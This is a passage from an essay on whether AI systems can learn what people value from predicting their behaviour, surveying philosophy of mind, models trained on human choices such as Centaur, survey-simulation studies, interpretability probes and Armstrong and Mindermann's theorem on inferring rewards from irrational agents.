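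Marta may also object to the lie even if he would never find out. Dennett's list of basic desires doesn't include honesty, so an AI would have to learn that she objects from how she or people like her have reacted to lies before. The method lets an AI attribute such a desire to her, but the AI can't derive it from human biology and the layout of the room.

### Are people rational enough?

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that the method assumes too much rationality. His essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, written some thirty years before this reprint) describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. If the boy is perfectly rational, he must either think that a quarter is worth 23 cents or be cheating. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet. In another example, someone with a severe chocolate allergy eats a chocolate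 bar despite knowing that one taste means a week of painful hives. We describe people like this every day, but a theory of perfectly rational agents can't account for them.

Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The first is that the gap between real people and perfectly rational ones is small. When a prediction fails, we suspect that the person didn't hear, or wanted something else, before we question their rationality. We give up on the intentional stance only in extreme cases, and then rely on known patterns of response, as an asylum attendant may do with a patient who does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. Dennett also argued that natural selection would not have produced creatures with mostly false beliefs. Stich answered that selection favours useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will have many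 false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it may live longer as a result.

The second reply is to allow for agents with particular weaknesses in memory or reasoning. Dennett was uneasy about this at first, and in *Intentional Systems* he compared it to finding that poor chess players make an average of three illegal moves a game and concluding that their version of chess has a rule permitting three. He thought this would confuse the rules the players follow with the mistakes they get away with. In a later paper that Stich quotes, he accepted that we learn much about people's failings from experience, but insisted that we add this knowledge to a framework that assumes rationality.

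Stich preferred the second reply, but he thought we judge other people by comparing them with ourselves, not with an ideal of rationality. He imagines a factory worker, Otto, whose instructions are to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. Otto sees the light and remembers the instructions, but does nothing because it never occurs to him to order the evacuation. We find this excuse very hard to accept. But we readily excuse an engineer who missed a danger sign because inferring it from his data required a theorem nobody had yet proved. Both men fell short of perfect rationality, but we can imagine ourselves making only the engineer's mistake.

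An AI can't rely on this comparison. If it never makes slips in arithmetic, it will find the boy at the lemonade stand as baffling as Otto. It therefore has to learn from evidence when people forget things, miscalculate and give in to temptation. The method can still be useful to an AI, but Stich's objection means that the AI must know more, mostly about people's weaknesses rather than their values. This also makes the description longer. Dennett conceded that predictions become more cumbersome with each imperfection one allows for, until one is using the design stance.

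### Traits, habits and promises

The philosopher Kristin Andrews thinks that people can usually predict each other without attributing beliefs and desires. In *Do Apes Read Minds?* (Andrews, 2012), she discusses an example in which a Mr Gardner agrees to bring home wine, and points out that people generally do what they say they will. Martians who studied humans could discover this rule and predict that he will bring a bottle without considering what he wants. Similarly, we know that people duck when someone throws a brick at them, and that bank tellers hand over money when customers ask to withdraw it.

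Her view is called pluralistic folk psychology. Folk psychology is people's everyday understanding of one another. On this view, people predict others in many ways: from past behaviour, from traits such as generosity, from stereotypes, from what they would do themselves, or from the situation. For example, a cyclist who has just finished a long ride will probably drink some water and take a shower.

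Andrews also doubts that predictions from beliefs and desires are especially accurate. In a textbook example, Mary is expected to skip a faculty meeting because she can't stand Fred and believes he'll be there. But she may go anyway if she has a tenure review coming up, and whether she has said she'll go is a safer guide. Similarly, if a man wants an ice cream and likes ten of the fifteen flavours, his desire doesn't settle which he will choose, but if he orders pistachio 80% of the time, pistachio is a good prediction.

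Andrews cites an experiment by the psychologists Wilson and LaFleur, who asked students to predict whether they would be friendly towards another student. Those who first considered their reasons were more confident in their predictions but less accurate. Andrews suggests that people tend to settle on the first plausible reason they think of. This is a fault in how people use the method, and an AI that compared many possible reasons might avoid it.

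Neil Van Leeuwen (2013), in a review also titled *Do Apes Read Minds?*, suspects that when we use these shortcuts, we attribute beliefs and desires without noticing. We expect the cyclist to go to the kitchen because we assume he knows where it is. If he doesn't, we expect him to ask or look for it. Ghijsen (2019), in *Traits, beliefs and dispositions in a pluralistic folk psychology*, replies that knowing a person's habit is often enough. If a colleague always gets a coffee when she arrives at the office, we can predict that she'll get one tomorrow, and it adds little to say that she wants coffee. Both seem right about their own examples, because the colleague's office will be the same tomorrow, whereas the cyclist may be in a house he doesn't know.

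### When the situation is new

Andrews accepts that her shortcuts work best in familiar settings. Someone's traits are a good guide to their behaviour mainly because we tend to meet them in the same kind of situation. A man who is patient at work may be impatient on a road trip. When a situation is new or someone acts unexpectedly, Andrews thinks we may have to consider what they believe and want. We use those beliefs and desires to explain what has happened, then use the explanation to predict what comes next.

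The philosopher Evan Westra argued in 2018 that even predictions from traits depend on beliefs and desires. A generous diner leaves a large tip when the service is good, and the brightness of the lamps usually makes no difference. Predicting the tip therefore requires knowing which features of the situation matter. Westra proposed that they are the ones the diner believes are relevant to her goals, and that this test can be applied even in very unfamiliar places. Ghijsen objected that we rarely know a particular diner's beliefs about lighting, and that anyone who knows how restaurants work already knows that service matters. But Ghijsen's solution only works for people who have that knowledge.

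Fewer situations will be new to an AI with records of millions of people than to any one person. It might predict most of what Marta does in a year from habits, traits and promises alone. But its own plans can create situations that its records don't cover. If no care home has ever offered lower fees in return for cameras in the kitchen, no family has a habit of accepting or refusing. To predict Marta's answer, the AI needs to learn something from her earlier choices that also applies to this one, such as how much she cares about money, her father's safety and his privacy. An AI that keeps putting people in new situations therefore needs to know their desires more than one that only watches them.

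Even then, the AI may predict badly, because several different sets of desires could explain everything Marta has done so far but lead to different predictions about the cameras. Perhaps she has never had to choose between her father's safety and his privacy. The AI would then have to ask her, try the offer on a few families first, or guess.

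## What models trained on human behaviour have learned about people

There is a theoretical argument that training an AI to predict people accurately also teaches it what they want, not just what they usually do. Researchers have begun to test this by training language models on people's choices and looking inside models for representations of their preferences.

### Why a compact model might contain values

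In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they did, so it would contain their values in the same sense that their bodies do. But nobody could find those values from the simulation alone, because it doesn't provide a rule for telling which movements of molecules amount to, for example, a woman wanting her father safe.

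Trees raise the same problem. A molecular simulation of a forest contains the trees without marking them out, yet many neural networks trained only to predict do have a simple representation of trees. A single neuron, or a particular combination of a few, becomes active when there is a tree. Wentworth's explanation is that these networks have limited capacity. The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no detectable difference to anything far away, because random disturbances in between wipe out its effects. A network that can't keep track of every detail does well to keep only what matters at a distance. Wentworth calls a concept that summarizes this information a natural abstraction, and he expects networks of many designs to arrive at the same ones. (Dennett's shorter descriptions save effort in much the same way.)

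Wentworth thought that "human" was a natural abstraction too, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would learn a simple representation of human values. He answered the objection that human values are a jumble of rules of thumb left over from evolution by arguing that a tree is also a jumble inside, but "tree" is still a useful summary.

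He later narrowed the claim, explaining that he had meant only that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, were likely to be natural abstractions. He had since become more confident of this, at 85% or more. He was much less sure about human values themselves, because they vary between cultures far more than the idea of a tree does.

The narrower claim leaves out much of what an AI would need. Marta and her brother both understand safety, privacy and paying one's share, and an AI with these concepts can follow their argument. But to predict how it ends, the AI has to know how much each of them cares about each thing, which varies from person to person. The reasoning behind the claim also applies only to facts that affect other things. It gives an AI reason to summarize Marta's wish to keep her father safe, which affects her phone calls,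 her bank balance and her brother's weekends, but not her idealized values, which have no effects.

### A model of ten million choices

Centaur is the largest attempt to train a model directly on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1, an open language model made by Meta. Their data set, Psych-101, covers 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In one typical experiment, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. Binz and colleagues rewrote each person's session as text, then added parameters equal to 0.15% of Llama's own and trained them to predict each choice from the text before it.

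The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that weren't in its training data. They compared it with Llama without the extra training, and with specialized models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choice a person made, converted from the published scores.

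| What was new to Centaur | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| The story around a familiar task (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| The number of slot machines (three) | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| The whole subject (law-school logic questions) | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. The comparison put the specialized models at some disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to one person at a time, and here a single set of parameters had to fit everyone. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it. In another test, which used economic games, Centaur correctly predicted 64% of people's moves and 35% of an artificial player's, so it seems to have learned something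 specific to humans.

### What Centaur's critics found

Some critics suspected that Centaur had learned statistical quirks of the data. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it did best and removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur did worse, but it still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models on all four tasks, even when following the instructions would have meant always answering "J". On two of the tasks, it beat the specialized models even when it saw only the person's earlier choices and no description of the options.

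A broader test suggests that the shortcut Liu and Ding found works only on some tasks. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and ran eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the text removed or replaced. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over random guessing. When they replaced the details of what people saw and were told with phrases like "some points" and "a shape", the models did worse than random guessing. On average, these models do rely on what the options are and what happened after each choice.

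Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting the choices of new people in familiar experiments. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training. Training on millions of human choices had taught the models how people behave in familiar kinds of experiment, but much of what helped with unfamiliar ones seems to have come from their general training on text.

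Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than predicting a whole series. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines that swap their odds halfway through. A model that always expects a person to repeat their last choice will be right most of the time, because people seldom switch. But when it plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same machine long after the odds have changed. Centaur has a milder form of this problem. It predicted single choices in this task better than Llama did, but when continuing from its own choices it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched. It also made more errors than people do on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data.

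Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur on its own choices, and found that it scored about as well as people on another slot-machine task and explored the machines to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues tried the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, didn't adjust to how many turns were left. So a model can match people's overall score without responding as they do to the factor the task was designed to study. This weakness would matter for an AI that plans six months ahead, because it has to build each prediction on the one before and can't correct its model by seeing what Marta does each day.

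Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur can recall more digits and respond faster than people can. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it includes no account of the mechanism that produces people's choices. Oh and Gobet agree that such models aren't theories of cognition, but recommend them for estimating how much of people's behaviour is predictable. An AI built only to predict people doesn't need an account of the mechanism, so the digit recall matters more. It suggests that Centaur hadn't fully learned the limits of human ability.

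Centaur also couldn't have learned much from Psych-101 about what any one person wants. Each person appears in only one experiment, so the data contain no evidence of whether someone who takes big risks on slot machines also takes them with savings, or is generous to strangers. An AI needs to know such connections to apply what it has learned about Marta in one situation to another.

### Predicting one person's answers

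Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) followed the same people from one task to another in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered survey questions, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. They repeated these tasks two weeks later, which showed how consistent each person was. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 receives information about one participant and has to answer as that person would.

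On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the results were:

| Method | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude, given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers, given the same information | 75.2% |
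| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude's best result is 92% of the participants' own consistency, but that figure overstates how close the task is to being solved, because a guesser who knows nothing about the individual can score 59.3%. The participants' own score is 20 points higher than that, and Claude's is about 13 points higher, or two-thirds of the gap.

A good enough model could predict participants' answers more accurately than the participants repeat them. Suppose Marta would say yes to a question on 80% of days and no on the rest. Her answers on two random days would match 68% of the time, but an AI that always predicted yes would be right 80% of the time.

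Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped too closely with the interview, but the transcripts still gave the answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model can infer that someone who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. When they discarded a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a small part of what people say about themselves can reveal a good deal about their other answers.

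A model can also get many survey answers right without a deep understanding of the person. Decision trees, a standard statistical method that doesn't process language, scored 72.6% in the same study, almost the same as Claude, though they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) describes earlier work in which the similarity in meaning between questions explained 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire. Someone who agrees that their boss inspires them will probably also agree that their boss motivates them, and a model can predict this without knowing anything about the person or the boss.

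Claude predicted people's choices in economic games much less accurately. In one of these, the dictator game, a player decides how to divide some money with another player who has no say. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's predictions across five games were off by 0.29 on average when it had both the interview and the survey answers, while predicting the average choice for everyone would have been off by 0.28. People's choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so they weren't behaving randomly. The interview and survey answers made Claude slightly worse at telling who would do what than it was with basic facts alone. Its predictions were too close to the choices that earn the most money.

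The interviews helped Claude predict what people would say about politics, religion and their families, but not what they would do with money. Someone who shares money in the dictator game may do so because they care about fairness or the other player, not because they miscalculated. A model of ordinary desires should include how much they care. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour under particular incentives. Training a smaller model on other participants' choices didn't solve the problem, because the model then predicted nearly the same choice for everyone.

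### New questions and unusual people

Predictions also get worse when the question is new. Before a 2026 survey, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) had a language model predict the average answers to questions that hadn't been asked before. The model's ranking of the questions by average answer correlated at 0.71 with the ranking from people's real answers. Answers to a different set of questions, asked in both 2025 and 2026, correlated at 0.98 between the two years, so changes in public opinion probably don't explain the model's errors. The model did better on questions about what people do and experience (0.85) than on questions about their attitudes. Similarly, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that Kim and Lee's model, trained on the General Social Survey, filled in people's missing answers well but did worse on questions nobody had yet asked.

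Models also tend to make people too similar. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had 31 language models estimate, from profiles of 30 real people, how much each person disliked change. The models' average answers were plausible, but for 29 of the 31 models, the answers varied less from person to person than the real ones did. The models also relied heavily on one part of the profile. If a person had said that certain changes weren't relevant to them, the models tended to infer that the person disliked change, which doesn't follow.

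A high rate of correct predictions can hide this fault. If 90% of families would accept cameras in the kitchen, an AI that always predicts acceptance will be right about 90% of them but will never foresee an objection. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that rewording a model's instructions can make it right about more individuals but less accurate about the group as a whole. The group's unusual members may matter most for an AI that needs to know who will object.

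Some of these failures may come from how companies train chatbots. Oh and Gobet chose models without that training, citing a 2026 finding by Binz and others that the training makes language models less human-like. A chatbot that is bad at imitating selfish, forgetful or inconsistent people may still have learned a lot about them. The studies above measure models' answers about what people will do, so they could underestimate what the models have learned.

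### Looking for preferences inside the models

Another way to find out what a model knows is to examine its internal activity, which at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers often train a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates some fact from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the model represents the fact in roughly the simple way that Wentworth expected. *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists several successes, including probes for political ideology and for whether a passage's tone is positive or negative. For tone, researchers also changed the model's activity along a single direction, and the tone of its output changed. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the model uses the information.

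Researchers have also studied preferences themselves. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity which of two answers was preferred, and the probes could separate the two kinds of answer to varying degrees. *SparseRM* (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at a time. It could distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones using a small number of these features. On a test of truthfulness, these features included one each for untrue remarks, disagreement and joking.

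*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looked inside a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers by how much people would like them. Some of its features were more active on answers that people preferred. One responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another to calculations and programming. (GPT-4o, another language model, wrote these descriptions after reading passages that activated each feature, so they are only approximate.)

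These findings fit Wentworth's narrower claim better than his original one. People care about privacy, truth and respect, and models do seem to have fairly simple representations of them. A privacy feature could help an AI recognize that cameras in the kitchen might upset a family, but the AI couldn't work out from that feature alone whether Marta would give up some of her father's privacy to keep him safe. Preferences between a chatbot's answers are also a narrow sample of what people want. And because a reward model learns from people's ratings, its features don't show what training for prediction alone would produce.

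Wentworth himself warned that even a simple representation of human values might be hard to recognize, because nobody knows what kind of thing to look for. Researchers can check a feature for trees against pictures of trees, but to check a feature for what Marta values, they would first have to decide what counts as valuing something.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In physics, researchers already know the laws a model should learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this to test whether a model that predicts well has learned why things happen. They trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns, all generated from Newton's laws. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

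They then gave it a little further training to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's law should have done this easily, because the force depends simply on the masses and the distance, but the network did badly. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its answers and found a nonsensical one. When they repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law.

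They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always suggested legal ones. After some further training to reconstruct the board, a network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. It had kept track of enough of the board to suggest legal moves, as one would expect from the value of information. By the same reasoning, an AI that only has to predict whether Marta will sign may not distinguish a daughter who is content from one who has given up arguing.

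A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), shows that the result depends heavily on how researchers set up the training. The researchers gave similar networks exact coordinates instead of dividing space into thousands of boxes, and added small errors to the training data so that the networks learned to recover from their own mistakes. A network given only a planet's last two positions represented the gravitational force almost perfectly. One given the last hundred positions instead represented the shape of the ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton, and it represented the force less exactly.

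The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, because small errors affected it less. So training that rewards only accuracy could favour the shallower model. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network must learn the underlying law to predict well in situations very unlike its training data, though they didn't test this.

Wentworth's argument partly survives these results. The ellipse is a compact summary that Liu and colleagues could find in the network with a simple probe, but it doesn't explain why planets move as they do. Similarly, an AI risks learning a compact summary of Marta's habits rather than of her desires. This might be especially likely if it has ten years of her emails, since it can often predict what she'll do next by continuing the pattern, while an AI that meets her for the first time has to think about what she wants.

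### How far the comparison with people goes

Vafa and colleagues' work shows that accurate predictions don't prove a model has learned what causes the behaviour it predicts. This applies to Centaur's scores and Claude's survey answers as well as to predictions of orbits. Models of people may still have learned about desires, and there are reasons to expect them to do better than the orbit model did.

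The orbit data contained the planets' positions but not the forces on them, whereas much of what people write is about what they want and why. A language model will predict the next sentence of Marta's email to her brother better if it can infer that she is angry about the money. Its training text contains millions of examples of desires, reasons and actions described together.

The orbit model also had only one kind of task. It never had to predict the path of a planet that had been pushed off course, or to steer one, so learning the shape of past orbits was enough. An AI that negotiates with people, comforts them and sells them things is closer to the robust agents in Richens and Everitt's theorems, so it has more need to learn what drives people. It may still learn rules of thumb instead, if they work in most of the situations it meets.

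But Vafa and colleagues could check their model's answers only because they already knew the law of gravity, and no one has a similar law for Marta. The best available substitute is to test whether a model's predictions hold up when circumstances change. So far, models do well above chance on new survey questions and new experiments, but noticeably worse than on familiar ones, and they do poorly when real money is at stake.

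Researchers could also run something closer to Vafa and colleagues' test on people. They could tell a model about a few trade-offs Marta has made, such as paying more for a home nearby, and ask it to predict her choices in others it hasn't seen. If the model has a single account of what she cares about, its answers should be consistent with each other and match hers, whether the question is about money, her job or her father's privacy. If it has learned separate rules for separate topics, it may predict each familiar kind of choice well but still go wrong when these concerns conflict.

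## Why perfect prediction does not settle what a person values

Today's models predict people least accurately in new situations, though better models will presumably improve on this. Even if a model could predict everything Marta's brother would do in any situation, its predictions might not be enough to determine what he values. His behaviour depends both on what he wants and on how well he pursues it, and different combinations of the two can produce identical behaviour.

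### One habit, two explanations

Every morning the brother takes a detour to avoid a street with a bakery, but whenever he is inside the bakery, he buys a cake. Perhaps he values his health but is weak-willed, so he stays away because he knows he would give in. Or perhaps he values cake but is too anxious about his image. He stays away because he dreads looking greedy, although nobody would really care. Once inside, he feels that he already looks greedy and may as well enjoy himself.

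The two explanations can match exactly, as these invented numbers show:

| | Values health, weak-willed | Values cake, anxious |
|---|---|---|
| What a cake is really worth to him | −5 | +3 |
| What distorts his judgement | The smell adds 8 once he is inside | Dread subtracts 8 until he is inside |
| How going in seems to him from the street | −5 | −5 |
| How buying a cake seems to him once inside | +3 | +3 |

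Either way, someone would have to offer him more than 5 to go in, and more than 3 to leave without a cake. An AI needs the first row of the table to help him, but not to predict what he does or sell him cakes. To help, it should plan routes that avoid the bakery if he values his health, or reassure him that nobody is looking if he values cake.

Even a new kind of choice may not show which explanation is right. The AI could offer to have a cake delivered tomorrow in a plain box, so that nobody would know. If he refused, his refusal would suggest that he cares about his health. But he may also be anxious about how he looks to himself, and ordering a cake a day ahead may feel greedier to him than buying one on impulse. With that adjustment, the second explanation again fits everything he does.

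### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; NeurIPS 2018) that such an adjustment is always possible. They describe a person by a policy, a reward and a planner. The *policy* is what the person would do in every situation. The *reward* represents what the person is after by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The *planner* is a rule that turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. They assume that the AI already knows the whole policy, so it has nothing left to learn by watching the person.

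Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. The brother's behaviour is therefore compatible with his loving cake, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated. Such a planner is implausible, but ruling it out takes an assumption about how people plan that can't be derived from his behaviour.

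Whatever an AI does to help a person, the person might have a reward under which the AI's regret (its shortfall from the best plan) is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because the AI can't rule out either a reward or its exact opposite. Suppose plans score between −10 and 10, so the largest regret is 20. If the AI's plan scores 4, its regret is 6. Under the opposite reward, the same plan scores −4 and its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to 20, so one of them must be at least 10.

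### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists also face rival theories that fit all the evidence. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Any experiment that counted against this theory would also count against general relativity, but scientists reject the angels because the theory without them is simpler.

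One might hope to reject silly planners in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. They found that some useless explanations are among the simplest of all:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the brother |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
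| Perfectly rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He never makes a mistake |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever he in fact does, 0 for anything else | He always does the worst thing he can |

These three explanations are simple because each adds only a line or two to the shortest program that works out what the brother would do in any situation. No explanation that fits him can be much shorter than that program, because running the explanation's planner on its reward reproduces his whole policy. Banning these three wouldn't help much, since other explanations could combine them, for instance by using one on weekdays and another at weekends.

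An AI also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose the brother values health and pursues it with certain weaknesses. The opposite explanation is that he values illness, but his planner has the same weaknesses and reverses the reward before using it. Both explanations predict the same behavior, and the program for the second is barely longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the useless ones. A sensible planner has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

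This part of the case is open to doubt. The shortest program that predicts a person's behaviour may well work by simulating how the person decides. If people have something like goals, which they pursue imperfectly, the program might contain those goals, just as a short description of the planets' paths contains the law of gravity. Dennett's argument about compact descriptions gives some reason to expect this. But the AI would still have to decide which parts of the program represent the brother's values and which get in his way, and the mirror-image explanation would still fit his behaviour.

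### Which acts are mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks even this "easy" problem is wide open.

An AI with a perfectly accurate model of a person could do exactly what that person would do, mistakes included. To do better, it has to know which of the person's actions to copy and which to correct, and more accurate predictions won't help with that. Christiano therefore calls the model of people's mistakes "the main affair". A crude model of mistakes is enough for narrow tasks such as driving across town, where an AI can treat most departures from the best route as random errors. Christiano doubts that such a model would work for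 designing a city or running a company.

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans showed how a crude model of mistakes can mislead. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. They had a program estimate from her behaviour how much she cared about finishing. One version assumed that she was rational apart from random slips. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. Another version allowed for the possibility that she gives too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

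Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An AI that thinks this person enjoys boring work will predict 99% of their actions correctly. An AI that understands the goal could get all of them right, but with two small errors about the plan it would score lower than the AI that has the person's values completely wrong. Here the two explanations do make different predictions, but training for accuracy could still favour the wrong one, as it could with the planets' orbits.

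Improving the model of people's mistakes may still be worthwhile. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but that case is contrived, because the person's quirks have to fall on exactly the actions that the AI happened to record. The paper also proves that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided that people respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. In simulated tasks and a video game with human players, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward. These results assume that the right model of the person would pick out a single reward,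 so they help only once someone has supplied a roughly correct planner.

### What new circumstances can reveal

Economists also infer what people want from what they do. They usually assume a planner: people maximize their expected reward given their beliefs, apart from random influences that the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review what this assumption makes possible. (Inverse reinforcement learning is computer scientists' name for working out a reward from behaviour.)

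Behaviour still doesn't determine the reward, because the observer also has to work out people's beliefs and how much they discount the future. By Rawat and Rust's count, a policy for 10 situations with 3 actions in each contains 20 independent numbers, while the preferences and beliefs behind it contain 321. A reward that scores each action by the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits perfectly. This resembles the explanation in which the brother never makes a mistake.

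Knowing people's beliefs and how they discount the future still leaves some ambiguity about what they value. Adding a bonus for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving, adjusted for discounting, doesn't change a person's best choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) includes a proof that no amount of data from a single environment can reveal such changes, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to more general environments.

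Suppose Marta must ring a home to join its waiting list before she can get a place there. On one account, the call is worth −1 to her and the place is worth 10. A second account moves 4 from the place to the call, making the call worth 3 and the place 6. The total is 9 on both, so both predict that she will ring. If the home closes its list but still answers the phone, the first account predicts that she will stop ringing, because the call is worth −1 and no longer leads to a place, while the second predicts that she will keep ringing because she likes the calls.

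Given the assumed planner, an AI that watches Marta before and after the change can tell which account is right. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that, under this kind of assumption, observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward, up to a constant. If the AI also has to work out how rational Marta is, more environments won't necessarily help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers her behaviour in all of them.

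Some recent work allows for people who choose badly, but it relies on other assumptions. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) recovers people's welfare from their imperfect choices for one particular form of limited rationality. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) does something similar for people who don't pay full attention to their options, provided the researcher knows what they believed beforehand or those beliefs weren't too far from the truth. The paper has no such result when the beliefs could be anything. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) narrows down the possible rewards by observing several imperfect people, but someone first has to state how imperfect each might be.

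Assumptions about the reward can be just as useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game. The researchers could then use the players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances.

### Caring about what one never sees

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour would leave some of their values undetermined. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people mostly care about latent variables, which are things they can't observe directly but use to explain what they do observe. Marta wants her father to *be* content in the home, but she can only judge this from his voice, his appetite and what the staff tell her, and she makes her choices based on that judgement. If the staff coached him to sound cheerful on the phone, she might behave just as she would if he were content.

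Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which ones they prefer. Some of these worlds have a genocide in an obscure country. Most of the pictures don't show it, so people rank those worlds as high as worlds without a genocide. A few pictures show mass graves on the news, and people rank those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

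Some things that people care about are beyond their influence. Marta may hope that a school friend who disappeared thirty years ago has had a happy life. If nothing she does could affect this, her choices won't show how much she cares. Other things people care about may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that doesn't believe in ghosts has to decide what, if anything, would satisfy that wish. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the things in a person's picture of it.

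Values like these can still have some effect on behaviour. Someone who cares about her father's contentment, not just cheerful phone calls, will visit unannounced and pay more for a home with surprise inspections. Her feelings about the missing friend may show only in what she says. Those feelings matter little for prediction unless the AI finds the friend, when her hope could start to affect what she does.

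### What people say and what they take for granted

The AI could ask about the missing friend or the cakes. LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that AI systems can't be robustly aligned with people's values without linguistic communication. But talking is also behaviour, so the theorem covers it. If the brother says he is trying to look after his health, he may mean it, or he may want to seem disciplined. To use his answer as evidence, the AI has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is modest but not always safe. Armstrong and Mindermann note that changing the order of questions can alter what people say about their own values.

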